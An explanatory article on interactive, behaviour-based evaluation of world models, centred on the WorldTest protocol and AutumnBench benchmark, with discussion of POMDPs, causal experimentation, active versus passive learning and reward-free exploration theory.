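# Interactive and behaviour-based evaluation of world models

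## World models and the four requirements for testing them

A world model is an agent's knowledge of how its environment behaves, which it can use to predict what will happen, plan what to do and notice when something has changed. The agent can be a person, a robot or a computer program. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting (*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026). AI researchers now try to build systems that learn such models themselves, but they disagree about how to tell whether a system has succeeded.

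One approach is to let the agent explore an unfamiliar environment, then give it tasks and score only what it does. A group led from the Basis Research Institute published a detailed protocol for this approach, WorldTest, in October 2025. The group also built AutumnBench, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing agents) that applies WorldTest to 43 small grid worlds.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what it aims to measure with the example of a person who cooks regularly in one kitchen. The cook can judge how much longer the food in a covered pot needs from the steam and the time elapsed, notice and adapt when someone moves the knives to another drawer, and plan the steps for a given set of recipes. The cook uses the same knowledge of the kitchen for all three tasks. Someone who had only memorized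 a single recipe might cook that dish just as well but struggle once the knives had been moved.

### One name for two things

Researchers also commonly use "world model" to mean a system that generates an environment for others to act in. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, generates video of an environment frame by frame as a user or a program moves through it. Such a system could generate a kitchen on a screen, but whoever used it would still have to learn their way around, whereas the cook already has that knowledge in their head.

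*WorldFoundry* (2026) defines a generative world model as one that maintains a persistent state of the environment and works out how interventions change it, which is a kind of knowledge. Good images are weak evidence of that knowledge. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li separated renderers, which produce images, from simulators, which predict how states change, and planners, which choose actions. Fortune (2026) quoted her complaint that a video model producing "physically impossible flames" and a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully "all go by the same name".

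This ambiguity also affects evaluation. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while a researcher in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) asks whether it improves performance on a task. Strong results by one standard therefore reveal little about performance by the other. The word "interactive" also has more than one meaning. In *iWorld-Bench* (2026), which covers 14 "interactive world models", it describes generated worlds that respond to commands, so the benchmark tests the generator. In AutumnBench, the grid worlds are ordinary programs that people wrote, and the benchmark tests the agent that explores them.

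### What there is to know about an environment

To pin down what an agent could know, researchers describe an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only some of what is there. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and the agent's action, and on nothing earlier. In the notation of Warrier and colleagues, a POMDP is a tuple $\langle S, A, O, T, \Omega \rangle$:

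- $S$ is the set of states. A state is everything true of the kitchen at one moment, including the temperature under the lid and the contents of closed drawers. The agent never sees it directly.
- $A$ is the set of actions, such as turning a knob.
- $O$ is the set of observations, such as the sight of steam.
- $T$, the transition function, gives the probability of each possible next state, for every state and action.
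- $\Omega$, the observation function, gives the probability of each observation in the same way.

The usual textbook version adds a reward function. WorldTest leaves it out of the environment that the agent explores.

One run through an environment produces a trajectory, the sequence of the agent's observations and actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes it as $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action given the trajectory so far.

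An agent that knew $T$ and $\Omega$ could keep track of the hidden state by updating a belief $b$, a probability for each state it might be in. In the simpler case where observations depend on the state alone, the update is

$$b_t(s) \propto \Omega(o_t \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s \mid s', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s').$$

The sum updates the old belief using the rules of change, and the factor in front corrects the result using the new observation. Suppose the cook, judging by elapsed time alone, believes the pot is boiling with probability 0.5, and that the pot gives off heavy steam with probability 0.8 if it is boiling and 0.2 if it is not. When the cook sees heavy steam, the two products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the cook's belief that the pot is boiling rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

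In an unfamiliar environment, the agent has to infer $T$ and $\Omega$ from its own trajectories. Zhu points out that past observations would help even an agent that could see the whole physical state, because they show which rules are in force. People and neural networks rarely hold these functions in a form that an examiner could read directly, so the examiner has to find questions whose answers depend on the rules themselves. Warrier and colleagues call these environment-level queries, and their examples are what will happen behind an obstruction, whether the rules have changed, and whether one state can be reached from another. A record of past runs may not be enough to answer the last question unless one of the runs reached the state, because a run that never gets there does not by itself show that the state is unreachable.

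### The four requirements

The October 2025 version of WorldTest is based on four requirements. A test of world models should be interactive, score only behaviour, set no goal while the agent explores, and evaluate the agent beyond the environment it explored.

The interaction requirement excludes tests in which someone else has already chosen the informative examples, because finding those examples is a different skill from inferring a rule from them. However, interaction alone does not guarantee that the agent learns anything. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) notes that many benchmarks of learning from experience use familiar settings, whose rules a language model may already have encountered in its training text. Such a model could explore aimlessly and still pass. None of the four requirements prevents this, but Warrier and colleagues address it by designing environments that are structurally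 unlike existing ones.

The requirement to score only behaviour means treating the agent as a black box. It rules out tests that require knowledge in a prescribed form, such as a program, a causal graph or a predicted video frame. Warrier and colleagues object that symbolic formats exclude many kinds of agent, including people, and that answers in ordinary language are too informal to mark automatically. A cook who cannot write out a kitchen's transition function would fail a test that required one, even if the cook knew the kitchen well.

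"Behaviour" covers more than final predictions. In some AutumnBench tasks, the agent predicts the hidden part of a scene by choosing from six options. In others, it has to report when a rule changed, or carry out a sequence of actions that brings part of the grid into a target arrangement. A plan that works is evidence about the agent's model even if the agent never states a prediction.

Goal-free exploration means that the agent receives no external reward or target while it is learning. An agent given a reward may learn only what helps it earn that reward. In the kitchen, an agent rewarded for finished dishes may come to favour the burner that cooks fastest, and its score would be the same whether or not it had understood anything about burners. An agent without an external goal can still set its own aims, for instance out of curiosity.

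The games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, are interactive, and the score depends only on the player's actions. Players get no instructions and have to work out what counts as winning. But each game has a goal from the first move, even though it is unstated, and exploratory moves count against the player because the score rewards solving each level in few actions.

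Testing agents beyond the environment they explored is meant to catch those that replay what worked before. François Chollet proposed a similar test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which measures how much experience a system trained on a game needs to master new variants that its developers have not seen. He wanted the variants to differ enough that the simplest program that plays the original game optimally would not play them optimally. In WorldTest, the altered version is called a derived challenge environment and has an explicit objective. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), the rules instead drift during exploration, without announcement, and the agent has to detect the drift from altered results.

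The WorldTest paper has since appeared at ICML 2026 as *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, and is now organised around such queries. It lists three differences from earlier set-ups: scoring that ignores how an agent represents its knowledge, goal-free interaction, and queries that go beyond the training setting. Interaction itself is no longer a separate item, because it makes up the first phase of the protocol. The requirements remain, but their justification is tighter, because an examiner alters the environment to pose a question that cannot be answered from the agent's own trajectories.

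### Gathering evidence and giving answers

A test can be both interactive and behaviour-based, although people sometimes treat the two as alternatives. "Interactive" describes how the agent gets evidence, and "behaviour-based" describes how the examiner scores the agent. Tests exist with both properties, with only one of them, and with neither.

| | Scored on a prescribed form of knowledge | Scored on behaviour |
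|---|---|---|
| **Agent receives fixed evidence** | CLEVRER (disputable) | ARC-AGI-1 |
| **Agent gathers its own evidence** | DiscoveryWorld (in part) | AutumnBench |

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, is a benchmark of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of input and output grids, 3.3 on average, and has to construct the output for a new input. It gets three attempts, and an answer is right only if every cell is right. The score doesn't depend on how the test-taker found the rule. The test-taker also can't choose which examples it sees, which Chollet listed as one of the benchmark's weaknesses. He suggested letting the test-taker request new inputs, propose solutions and get feedback, and scoring it by how much feedback it needed.

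*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) is harder to place. It contains 20,000 five-second videos of objects colliding on a tabletop and more than 300,000 questions about them. Some questions ask what happened and why. Others ask what will happen after the video ends, which can be scored because each simulation ran two seconds longer than its video, and others ask what would have happened had one object been absent. All the evidence is fixed footage. Warrier and colleagues classify the benchmark as representation-based, and in one passage they group "CLEVRER variants" with the interactive tests, although their comparison lists CLEVRER as static. The representation-based label is also doubtful. Each question comes with a program that expresses its logic, but a system under test need not produce one. It answers with a single word or picks from a list of options, much as an agent in AutumnBench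 picks one of six. There seems little reason to count such answers as behaviour in AutumnBench but not in CLEVRER. A clearer example for this cell of the table is the older practice of scoring a system on its error in predicting the next frame of a recorded video.

*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulated world in which an agent carries out scientific investigations, 120 of them across eight topics. Two of its three scores measure behaviour. One records whether the agent completed the task, and the other credits relevant steps along the way, such as using each instrument. The third score measures what the agent states in its reports or notes. In a task about tuning a reactor, for example, a person or a language model judges whether the agent has clearly stated that a crystal's frequency equals 96 times its densitometer reading plus 102. An agent that tuned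 the reactor correctly but wrote nothing down would lose those points.

### Where earlier tests fall short

Warrier and colleagues sort earlier evaluations into four overlapping families and compare 18 existing benchmarks with their own. The table gives their verdicts on some of these benchmarks, counting those labelled "static" as not interactive.

| Benchmark | Interactive | No prescribed form of answer | No reward while learning | Altered test environment |
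|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| CLEVRER | no | no | yes | yes |
| DiscoveryWorld | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Procgen | yes | yes | no | yes |
| NetHack | yes | yes | no | no |
| URLB | yes | yes | yes | no |
| AutumnBench | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Five of the eight static benchmarks in the full comparison satisfy every column except interaction. However, their "yes" for learning without reward is nearly uninformative, because a test with no exploration phase has no stage at which a reward could be given.

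Representation-based evaluations do not meet the requirement to score behaviour. DiscoveryWorld, the interactive example, arguably does not meet a different requirement, that exploration be reward-free. The agent sees the task description from the start, and points accrue for relevant steps as it works, so its exploration has a goal even if it receives no numerical reward during the task. DiscoveryWorld's "yes" in the column for that requirement is correct only if "reward" is read narrowly, as a numerical reward given during the task.

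The third family is named after Gym, a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, and includes Atari games, the dungeon game NetHack and Procgen, which uses a program to generate its levels. These benchmarks set an objective at the start and measure how well the agent achieves it. Warrier and colleagues compare ten interactive benchmarks with AutumnBench, and eight of the ten supply a reward during training. They object that a high score may come from a memorised policy. Procgen partly addresses this by testing agents on new levels, but the objective is the same one they trained on.

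Unsupervised reinforcement learning comes closest to WorldTest. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) lets an agent control a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker, for up to two million steps without external reward. During this phase the agent generates its own reward, for example by seeking out situations it predicts badly. It then gets 100,000 steps with an external reward to learn a task such as standing, running or doing a flip, and is scored on its performance afterwards. Warrier and colleagues object that both phases take place in the same environment, so nothing in the test goes beyond what action and reward sequences can show. They make the same objection to in-context reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the rules from a history of earlier play, and add that those histories contain rewards.

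The objection to URLB is fair, but it also applies to part of AutumnBench. In AutumnBench's planning tasks, the agent acts in the environment it has already explored, with a target added and the reset button removed. Under the WorldTest paper's formal definition, adding a reward is enough to create a derived challenge environment, and URLB's second phase does this. A clearer difference is that a URLB agent gets 100,000 further steps after exploration to learn from the reward, so its score reflects both what it knew beforehand and how fast it adapts. WorldTest has no such retraining period, so the agent must rely on the model it built while exploring and what it can observe during the test.

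## Letting the agent gather its own evidence

When a WorldTest examination begins, an agent has only its general knowledge and what it learned about the environment by exploring. In AutumnBench's interaction phase, the agent can press one of four arrow keys, click any cell of the grid, or choose a no-op, which moves the environment forward one step without any input. It can also reset the environment to its initial state any number of times, and it decides when to stop exploring and go to the test. Warrier and colleagues set no time limit, but an agent that never goes to the test gets no score.

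People and language models have the same options but use different interfaces. People see a coloured grid in a web browser that updates three to eight times a second, so the program enters a no-op whenever they do nothing. This lets them see what the environment does on its own without choosing an action. Language models receive the grid as rows of colour names, and nothing happens until they choose an action, so they have to choose a no-op to see the same thing.

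### One video, two explanations

Suppose a video shows a lamp and a button, and time runs in steps. Someone presses the button at steps 3, 6 and 9. The lamp is lit at steps 3, 6 and 9 and dark at all the others. At least two rules would produce this video:

- **Button rule:** the lamp lights whenever someone presses the button.
- **Timer rule:** the lamp lights at every third step, whatever happens to the button.

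Under the timer rule, the person in the video is just pressing in time with the lamp. Given the presses, both rules predict exactly what the video shows, so a viewer who starts by giving each rule a probability of 0.5 ends with the same probabilities. More footage doesn't help if the person keeps the same rhythm.

An agent that can act needs only one press to tell the rules apart. If it presses the button at step 1 and the lamp lights, the button rule is correct; if the lamp stays dark, the timer rule is. Pressing at step 3 is uninformative because the lamp lights under both rules, but the agent can then reset and try again. Waiting at step 3 would also work, since only the timer would then light the lamp.

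One test may not be enough if there are more than two candidate rules. The table adds a third, under which either the timer or the button lights the lamp.

| Rule | Press at step 1 | Press at step 3 | Wait at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | lit | lit | dark |
| Timer | dark | lit | lit |
| Either | lit | lit | lit |

If the lamp lights at step 1, the agent still has to wait at step 3 to tell the button rule from the third rule.

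Repeating an experiment also helps when an environment is partly random, as 17 of AutumnBench's 43 are. Suppose the lamp lights 90% of the time when its trigger occurs and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the button rule and the timer rule start out equally likely, and the lamp lights after a press at step 1, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the button rule. If the agent resets, presses at step 1 again and gets the same result, the odds rise to 81 to 1.

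### What observation can settle

The lamp is an example of a general problem in the theory of causation. Researchers often represent causes as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Passive observation shows which variables vary together, and which no longer do once the values of others are known. Several graphs can imply the same pattern, and researchers cannot tell them apart by observation alone. For example, if two variables vary together, either could cause the other.

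With three variables, observation can sometimes settle the direction of causation. A torch lights only if its battery and its bulb both work. Across many torches, knowing the state of the battery doesn't help predict the state of the bulb. But if a torch fails to light and its battery is good, the bulb must be broken. When two variables are independent in general but dependent once a third is known, this suggests that the third is their common effect.

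When observation doesn't settle the direction of causation between two variables, an experimenter can set one of them at random, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. If the other variable still varies with it, no matter what else the experimenter holds fixed, the randomised variable is a direct cause of the other. If not, the other variable may directly cause the randomised one, or neither may directly cause the other, so the pair needs a second test.

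Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments are needed to identify the whole causal graph. If the experimenter can randomise any number of variables at once, $\log_2(N) + 1$ experiments, rounded down, are enough for $N$ variables, and in the worst case that many are necessary. An experimenter who randomises one variable at a time may need $N - 1$. For 1,000 variables, that means up to 10 experiments with the first method and up to 999 with the second.

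Repeated halving reduces the number of experiments needed. With eight variables, the experimenter first randomises four of them, which tests every pair that has one member in each half. The second experiment randomises two variables from each half, and the third randomises one from each of the resulting pairs. By then every pair has been tested at least once with exactly one member randomised. A fourth round, of passive observation, shows which pairs are connected at all.

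The theorem assumes that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback and no sample selection bias, and that each experiment yields enough data to show exactly which variables are independent. Grid worlds with hidden states do not satisfy these assumptions, and an "experiment" in the theorem is a whole dataset rather than a single click. The formula therefore does not predict how many clicks an AutumnBench environment requires, but the theorem still shows that a planned series of interventions can be far shorter than one that tries each variable in turn.

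### Efficiency as the ability of interest

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* that evaluations should measure how efficiently an agent builds a world model, an ability they call world model induction, as well as how good the finished model is. They say most evaluations examine representations that a system learned from a large fixed dataset. A program that mastered one game over millions of steps may still adapt slowly to a new one. Chollet is a co-author, as are two of the researchers behind WorldTest, so this proposal and WorldTest are not independent.

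They describe learning as Bayesian inference at several levels of abstraction:

$$P(\Omega \mid e) \propto P(e \mid \Omega_1)\,P(\Omega_1 \mid \Omega_2) \cdots P(\Omega_n \mid \Omega_{n+1})$$

$\Omega$ stands for a world model (not the observation function of a POMDP), and $e$ for the evidence. $\Omega_1$ is a model of one environment, such as a mental map of New York. $\Omega_2$ and the levels above it hold more general knowledge, such as how physical objects behave, which also applies in other cities. The first factor measures how well the specific model predicts the evidence. The remaining factors measure how plausible that model was before the evidence, given the general knowledge.

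In the lamp world, a viewer who knows that buttons usually do something might give the button rule a probability of 0.9 before watching the video. Both rules predict the video equally well, so the probability stays at 0.9 afterwards. Such expectations let people guess correctly from very little evidence, but they can also make a test seem unnecessary when it isn't. The formula covers what to conclude from $e$, but not which action would produce the most useful $e$. Ying and colleagues discuss how to choose the action separately, drawing on research that treats children as small scientists whose actions help them decide between hypotheses.

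They propose to measure this ability with "novel games" that meet three requirements. Each game must have a new structure, with hidden rules, object properties or goals that players cannot look up or carry over from chess or Atari. It must be intuitive and learnable for average human players. And the set of games must be diverse, both in the kinds of model they require (of space, of physics, of other players' intentions) and in the ways players can learn, which could include instructions and demonstrations as well as exploration. Unlike WorldTest's four requirements, which concern the testing procedure, these concern the games. Games stop being novel as players gain experience, so Ying and colleagues want a process that keeps generating new ones.

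Warrier and colleagues state that AutumnBench's environments meet all three requirements. The third seems only partly met, since agents learn the rules of every environment the same way, by exploring it. The second has a drawback in any such benchmark, because games that suit human intuitions give people a head start. A measure of efficiency will therefore partly reflect how closely an agent's prior expectations resemble a person's. Ying and colleagues accept this because they want to measure human-like adaptation.

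One proposal for measuring sample efficiency is to give each agent a fixed budget of attempts and compare performance, then vary the budget to obtain a learning curve. Another is to count how many plays an agent needs to reach the average human level. AutumnBench's score uses neither measure, so an agent that identified the lamp's rule with one click would score the same as one that needed a thousand. ARC-AGI-3, which penalises extra actions, is closer to these proposals.

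A finer measure is possible when the examiner can list every hypothesis in advance. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, count the hypotheses consistent with the evidence before and after each test and define the information gained as

$$\text{InfoGain}_t = \log_2 \frac{N_{t-1}}{N_t}.$$

With two candidate rules for the lamp, pressing at step 1 gains one bit of information and pressing at step 3 gains none. The paper's own task has 32 hypotheses. The rules of an AutumnBench environment could be almost anything, so nobody could list all the hypotheses.

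### How people and models explored AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues recorded how people and five language models explored. All five models date from 2025, so the figures do not describe current models. Each environment is a program made up largely of rules that specify what happens when a condition holds. Rule coverage is the share of these rules that took effect at least once while the agent explored.

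| Agent | Rule coverage | Correlation of coverage with score | Environments without a reset (of 43) | Replay similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.5% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.637 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82.5% | 0.40 | 31 | 0.347 |
| o3 | 78.4% | 0.39 | 3 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 0.29 | 7 | 0.360 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 0.31 | 4 | 0.273 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.3% | 0.34 | 8 | 0.325 |

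Each model tended to score higher in the environments where it had triggered more of the rules. The correlation is statistically significant for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro (p = 0.058). There is almost no correlation for people, probably because they triggered nearly all the rules, so their coverage hardly varied.

These correlations are modest, and even the largest, 0.40, corresponds to only about 16% of the variation in scores. They also compare different environments, and an environment with a few obvious rules may be easier both to cover and to answer questions about. Claude triggered more than four-fifths of the rules but earned only about a quarter of the available points, so an agent can see a rule take effect without working out what the rule is. The coverage figures also do not measure efficiency, because they do not adjust for the length of exploration, which differed by about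 a factor of ten between people and models.

Replay similarity measures how closely an agent's actions just after a reset match those just before it. Warrier and colleagues took the length of the longest sequence of actions that appears in both in the same order, and expressed it as a proportion. If an agent presses right twice and clicks, then resets, presses right twice and waits, two of the three actions match, which gives 0.67. An agent that repeats a run with one change, to isolate the effect of that change, should have high similarity. People averaged 0.637, and the models between 0.188 and 0.360.

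The interface may account for part of this gap. The comparison keeps no-ops in the sequences, and the browser enters several per second while a person is only watching. Someone who watched for a while both before and after a reset would produce two similar sequences without testing anything. The same caution applies to the finding that resets and no-ops each made up 12.5% of people's distinct actions but together less than 7% of any model's.

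People did not always explore more widely than the models, either. In one environment, people clicked 75.7 distinct cells on average and the models between 7.0 and 23.3, but in another, people clicked just one and the models between 2.0 and 11.3. These figures, from Warrier and colleagues, contradict their statement that people clicked more distinct cells than every model in every environment.

The researchers present the link between resets and performance as an association and leave causal tests to future work, which could, for example, remove the reset button for some participants. The models' results suggest that resetting alone achieves little. Claude did not reset at all in 31 environments and had the highest coverage of the five models, while o3 reset in all but three environments and replayed the least.

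Published notes by Claude 4 Sonnet show more directly how a gap in exploration can mislead an agent. The environment contained a single blue cell that moves on its own. Claude pressed the arrow keys, saw the cell move, and concluded that the left key moved it right and the other three keys moved it left. At this stage, its notes don't mention a no-op, a step in which no key is pressed. In the test phase, it watched a recording in which the cell moved up and down with no key pressed, which it had never seen while exploring. This is much the same mistake as attributing a timer's effect to the button. In 27 of the 43 environments, something changes even when the agent does nothing, so waiting is often informative.

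### What passive data can teach

An agent can learn how to explore without exploring during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely to imitate recordings of an expert. In each recording, the expert first intervened on all five variables of a small causal system, then used the results to maximise one of them. The training recordings left out every system in which variable D influenced variable E. They then tested the agent on systems in which E depended most strongly on D. The agent intervened for itself, discovered the link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than those of four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations alone.

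Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. Given four worked examples of experiments on, for instance, an object's colour or shape, it could experiment successfully when texture mattered instead, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The learner only observed the recordings and examples, but they contained someone else's interventions. As Lampinen and colleagues put it, the data in a scientific paper "do not become observational" just because someone reads the paper instead of writing it.

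Later work partly supports this. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) classified only 21.63% of language models' exploration steps as strategic when the models had no examples to follow, and providing examples increased strategic data collection. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) attributes language models' causal knowledge to regularities in scientific writing, which track real causes because the writers understood them. In Ying and colleagues' formula, such reading supplies the general levels, $\Omega_2$ and above, but cannot supply $\Omega_1$ for an environment that nobody has described. Lampinen and colleagues' agent also had to intervene during the test rather than only watch.

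Passive learners can also fall behind when they receive the same data that an active learner collected. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, compared the two on 31 robot-control and game tasks, using agents that learn a world model and plan with it. The passive agents generally did worse. Their plans led them into situations that the data barely covered, and they could not find out that their models were wrong there. In a simple maze, the places on the active agent's final path appeared a median of 650 times in the data, while those on the path of a passive agent given the full record appeared a median of 54.5 times.

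However, a little interaction fixed most of the problem. An agent caught up with the active one when it could act for about 6% as many steps as its dataset contained. Adding exploration data also helped, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough. A dataset's usefulness therefore depends partly on what the recorded person or program was trying to do, since a record of successes leaves out most of the mistakes a learner will make.

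Fixed evidence has the advantage of separating inference from luck. Two agents may reason equally well, but if one happens to press the lamp's button at step 1 and the other at step 3, only one of them learns the rule. If both receive the same evidence, any difference in their answers must come from how they interpreted it.

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, randomly chosen inputs and outputs of hidden programs, artificial languages and equations. They gave the same kind of data to algorithms that perform Bayesian inference. GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10 observations, while the algorithms kept improving up to 100. Poor exploration cannot explain the difference, because GPT-4o did not choose its observations. An AutumnBench score alone would not rule out that explanation.

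But evidence can be more useful to the learner who chose it. GPT-4o improved when it chose its own inputs, and did less well when it was given the same inputs and outputs as a finished record (a yoked comparison). Samiei and colleagues found a similar effect in people. They asked 306 adults to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. When switching it on took two objects together, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right ones, against 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's. Only 12% of this group succeeded, perhaps simply because the mismatch confused them.

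The six language models in the same study did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests. The best of them, GPT-5, still found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials with the two-object machine, compared with 34 of the 51 people who ran their own tests. People seem to lose more than some models do when someone else picks the tests, so a comparison on fixed evidence could put people at a disadvantage unrelated to their reasoning ability.

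## Exploring without a goal, then being tested on something else

An agent that explores to earn points will explore differently from one that explores to learn how its world works. Suppose the button rule governs the lamp world, and an agent earns a point whenever the lamp is lit at step 3. On its first attempt it presses the button at step 3, gets the point and never tries anything else. It earns full marks without learning whether the lamp needs the button, because the lamp would also have lit at step 3 under the timer rule. More rounds with the same reward cannot reveal this gap in its knowledge, but asking it to light the lamp at step 2 would.

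WorldTest's third and fourth requirements, goal-free exploration and a test beyond the explored environment, both guard against this kind of habit.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the Atari game Pong. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the two are usually at about the same height. Agents that learned from the game's score came to rely on the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was. This works in ordinary Pong, so no number of ordinary games would reveal the problem. But when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents' scores fell. Maps of the screen areas that influenced the agents' choices had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer would have concluded that the agents were tracking the ball.

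Blüml and colleagues built more than 200 variations of Atari games. Most of them make the game easier, because a lower score on a harder game could just reflect the difficulty. In one variation of Freeway, for example, the chicken crosses a road where all the cars have stopped. About 130 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, one of the more robust agents, had trained on 200 million frames per game, and its performance dropped by more than half on 10 of the 15. The comparison favours people somewhat, because they had 15 minutes to get used to each variation while the agents could no longer learn. It also doesn't show that agents trained without rewards would have done better.

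### From an environment to a test

Warrier and colleagues define an environment-level query as a function

$$q : \mathcal{M} \to Y,$$

which assigns an answer from the set $Y$ to every environment in the set $\mathcal{M}$. "Does pressing the button at step 1 light the lamp?" is such a query. The answer is yes in the button environment and no in the timer environment. "Was the lamp lit at step 6 of this recording?" is not, because the answer depends on one run.

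To pose a query without requiring an answer in words, the examiner turns the explored environment into a new one in which the agent's actions serve as its answer. A function $\tau$ does this:

$$\tau : (M, \xi) \mapsto (M', R, H).$$

Here $M$ is the explored environment and $\xi$ is a task parameter, which fixes details such as the target or the cells to hide. The examiner draws $\xi$ from a distribution $P_\Xi$. The output is the derived challenge environment $M'$, an objective $R$ that turns a record of observations and actions into a score, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps the agent gets. Each type of task has its own $\tau$.

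The protocol has six steps:

1. The examiner tells the agent what type of task to expect, including the actions and observations that will be available and the general form of the scoring. The examiner does not reveal $\xi$, the altered rules, the specific target or any observation from $M'$.
2. The agent explores $M$ without reward, resets it as often as it likes, and builds an internal model $\widehat{M}$.
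3. When the agent chooses to go to the test, the examiner draws $\xi$ and computes $(M', R, H)$.
4. The agent uses $\widehat{M}$ to produce a policy $\pi$, which gives a probability for each action after any sequence of observations from $M'$.
5. The agent follows $\pi$ in $M'$ for $H$ steps, which produces a record $h'$.
6. The examiner computes the score $R(h')$.

The score depends only on $h'$, so an agent could do well without the internal model mentioned in steps 2 and 4. It could also do well by working things out during the test, because its policy responds to what it sees in $M'$.

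### Three tests of the lamp

The table gives an example of each of AutumnBench's three task types for an agent that has explored a lamp world governed by the button rule.

| Task | What $\xi$ specifies | What is different in $M'$ | What earns the point | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A recording (wait, wait, wait, press) with the lamp hidden at steps 3 and 4 | The agent steps through the recording, then chooses "lit" or "dark" for step 4 | Choosing "lit" | 5 |
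| Change detection | The timer rule replaces the button rule at step 5 | One rule | Reporting the first step at which the lamp breaks the old rule | 12 |
| Planning | The pattern dark, lit, dark, lit | The agent cannot reset | Producing the pattern | 4 |

In the prediction task, the examiner has to hide step 3 as well as step 4. Otherwise the agent would see the lamp stay dark at step 3, rule out the timer, and answer correctly without having learned anything beforehand. Even with both steps hidden, the task cannot distinguish the button rule from the rule that either the button or the timer lights the lamp, because both predict "lit". A single query only sorts environments into groups that share an answer, so the agent needs to identify the right group, not the exact environment.

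In the change detection task, the correct answer depends on what the agent does. If it presses at step 5 and the lamp stays dark, the agent can see that the old rule no longer holds. If it waits at step 5, the lamp stays dark under both rules, and the first sign of a change comes later, for instance when the lamp lights at step 6 without a press. Warrier and colleagues therefore define the change as the first step at which the run so far would have been impossible in the original environment, and they require the altered rule to take effect at exactly that step. This definition would not work for a faulty lamp that sometimes lights without a press and sometimes stays dark after one, because nothing it did would be impossible. For AutumnBench's random environments, the designers therefore have to choose changes that produce outcomes that were impossible under the old rules.

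Only one of the 16 possible sequences of pressing and waiting solves the planning task, so an agent acting at random would succeed about 6% of the time. WorldTest allows such a goal because $R$ depends on the whole record. AutumnBench's planning goals are simpler. Each is a single arrangement of part of the grid, and the agent succeeds if it reaches it at any point. The equivalent goal for the lamp would be "lit", which an agent could reach by pressing the button aimlessly.

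### What exploration without a reward can guarantee

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an agent has to explore if it will learn its goal only afterwards. They assume an environment with $S$ states, all of them fully visible, and $A$ actions. The agent explores in episodes of $H$ steps and receives no reward. It then gets a reward function and has to compute a good policy from its records, without going back to the environment. Their algorithm succeeds, with high probability, after a number of episodes of the order of

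$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithms and a term that matters less as $\epsilon$ shrinks. "Succeeds" means that the policy's expected total reward comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The guarantee holds for any number of reward functions at once, even if an adversary picks each one after seeing how the agent handled the last.

For each state and each step of the episode, the algorithm creates a temporary reward for being in that state at that step and learns policies that get there. It then runs policies drawn at random from this collection and estimates the transition function $T$ by counting how often each action led from one state to another. Once it receives a real reward function, it plans with the estimated $T$ as if it were exact.

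The algorithm can't learn much about states that are too hard to reach. In one of the paper's toy examples, the best policy for reaching a certain state succeeds once in a million attempts. The algorithm can ignore such states, since no policy would collect much reward there.

Jin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. An agent that knows its reward in advance needs only about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$. The difference is roughly a factor of $S$, so with 100 states, an agent that doesn't know its reward needs about 100 times as many episodes. This is because an agent with a known reward only has to learn how good an action's outcomes are on average, while one that must be ready for any reward has to learn the probability of each outcome.

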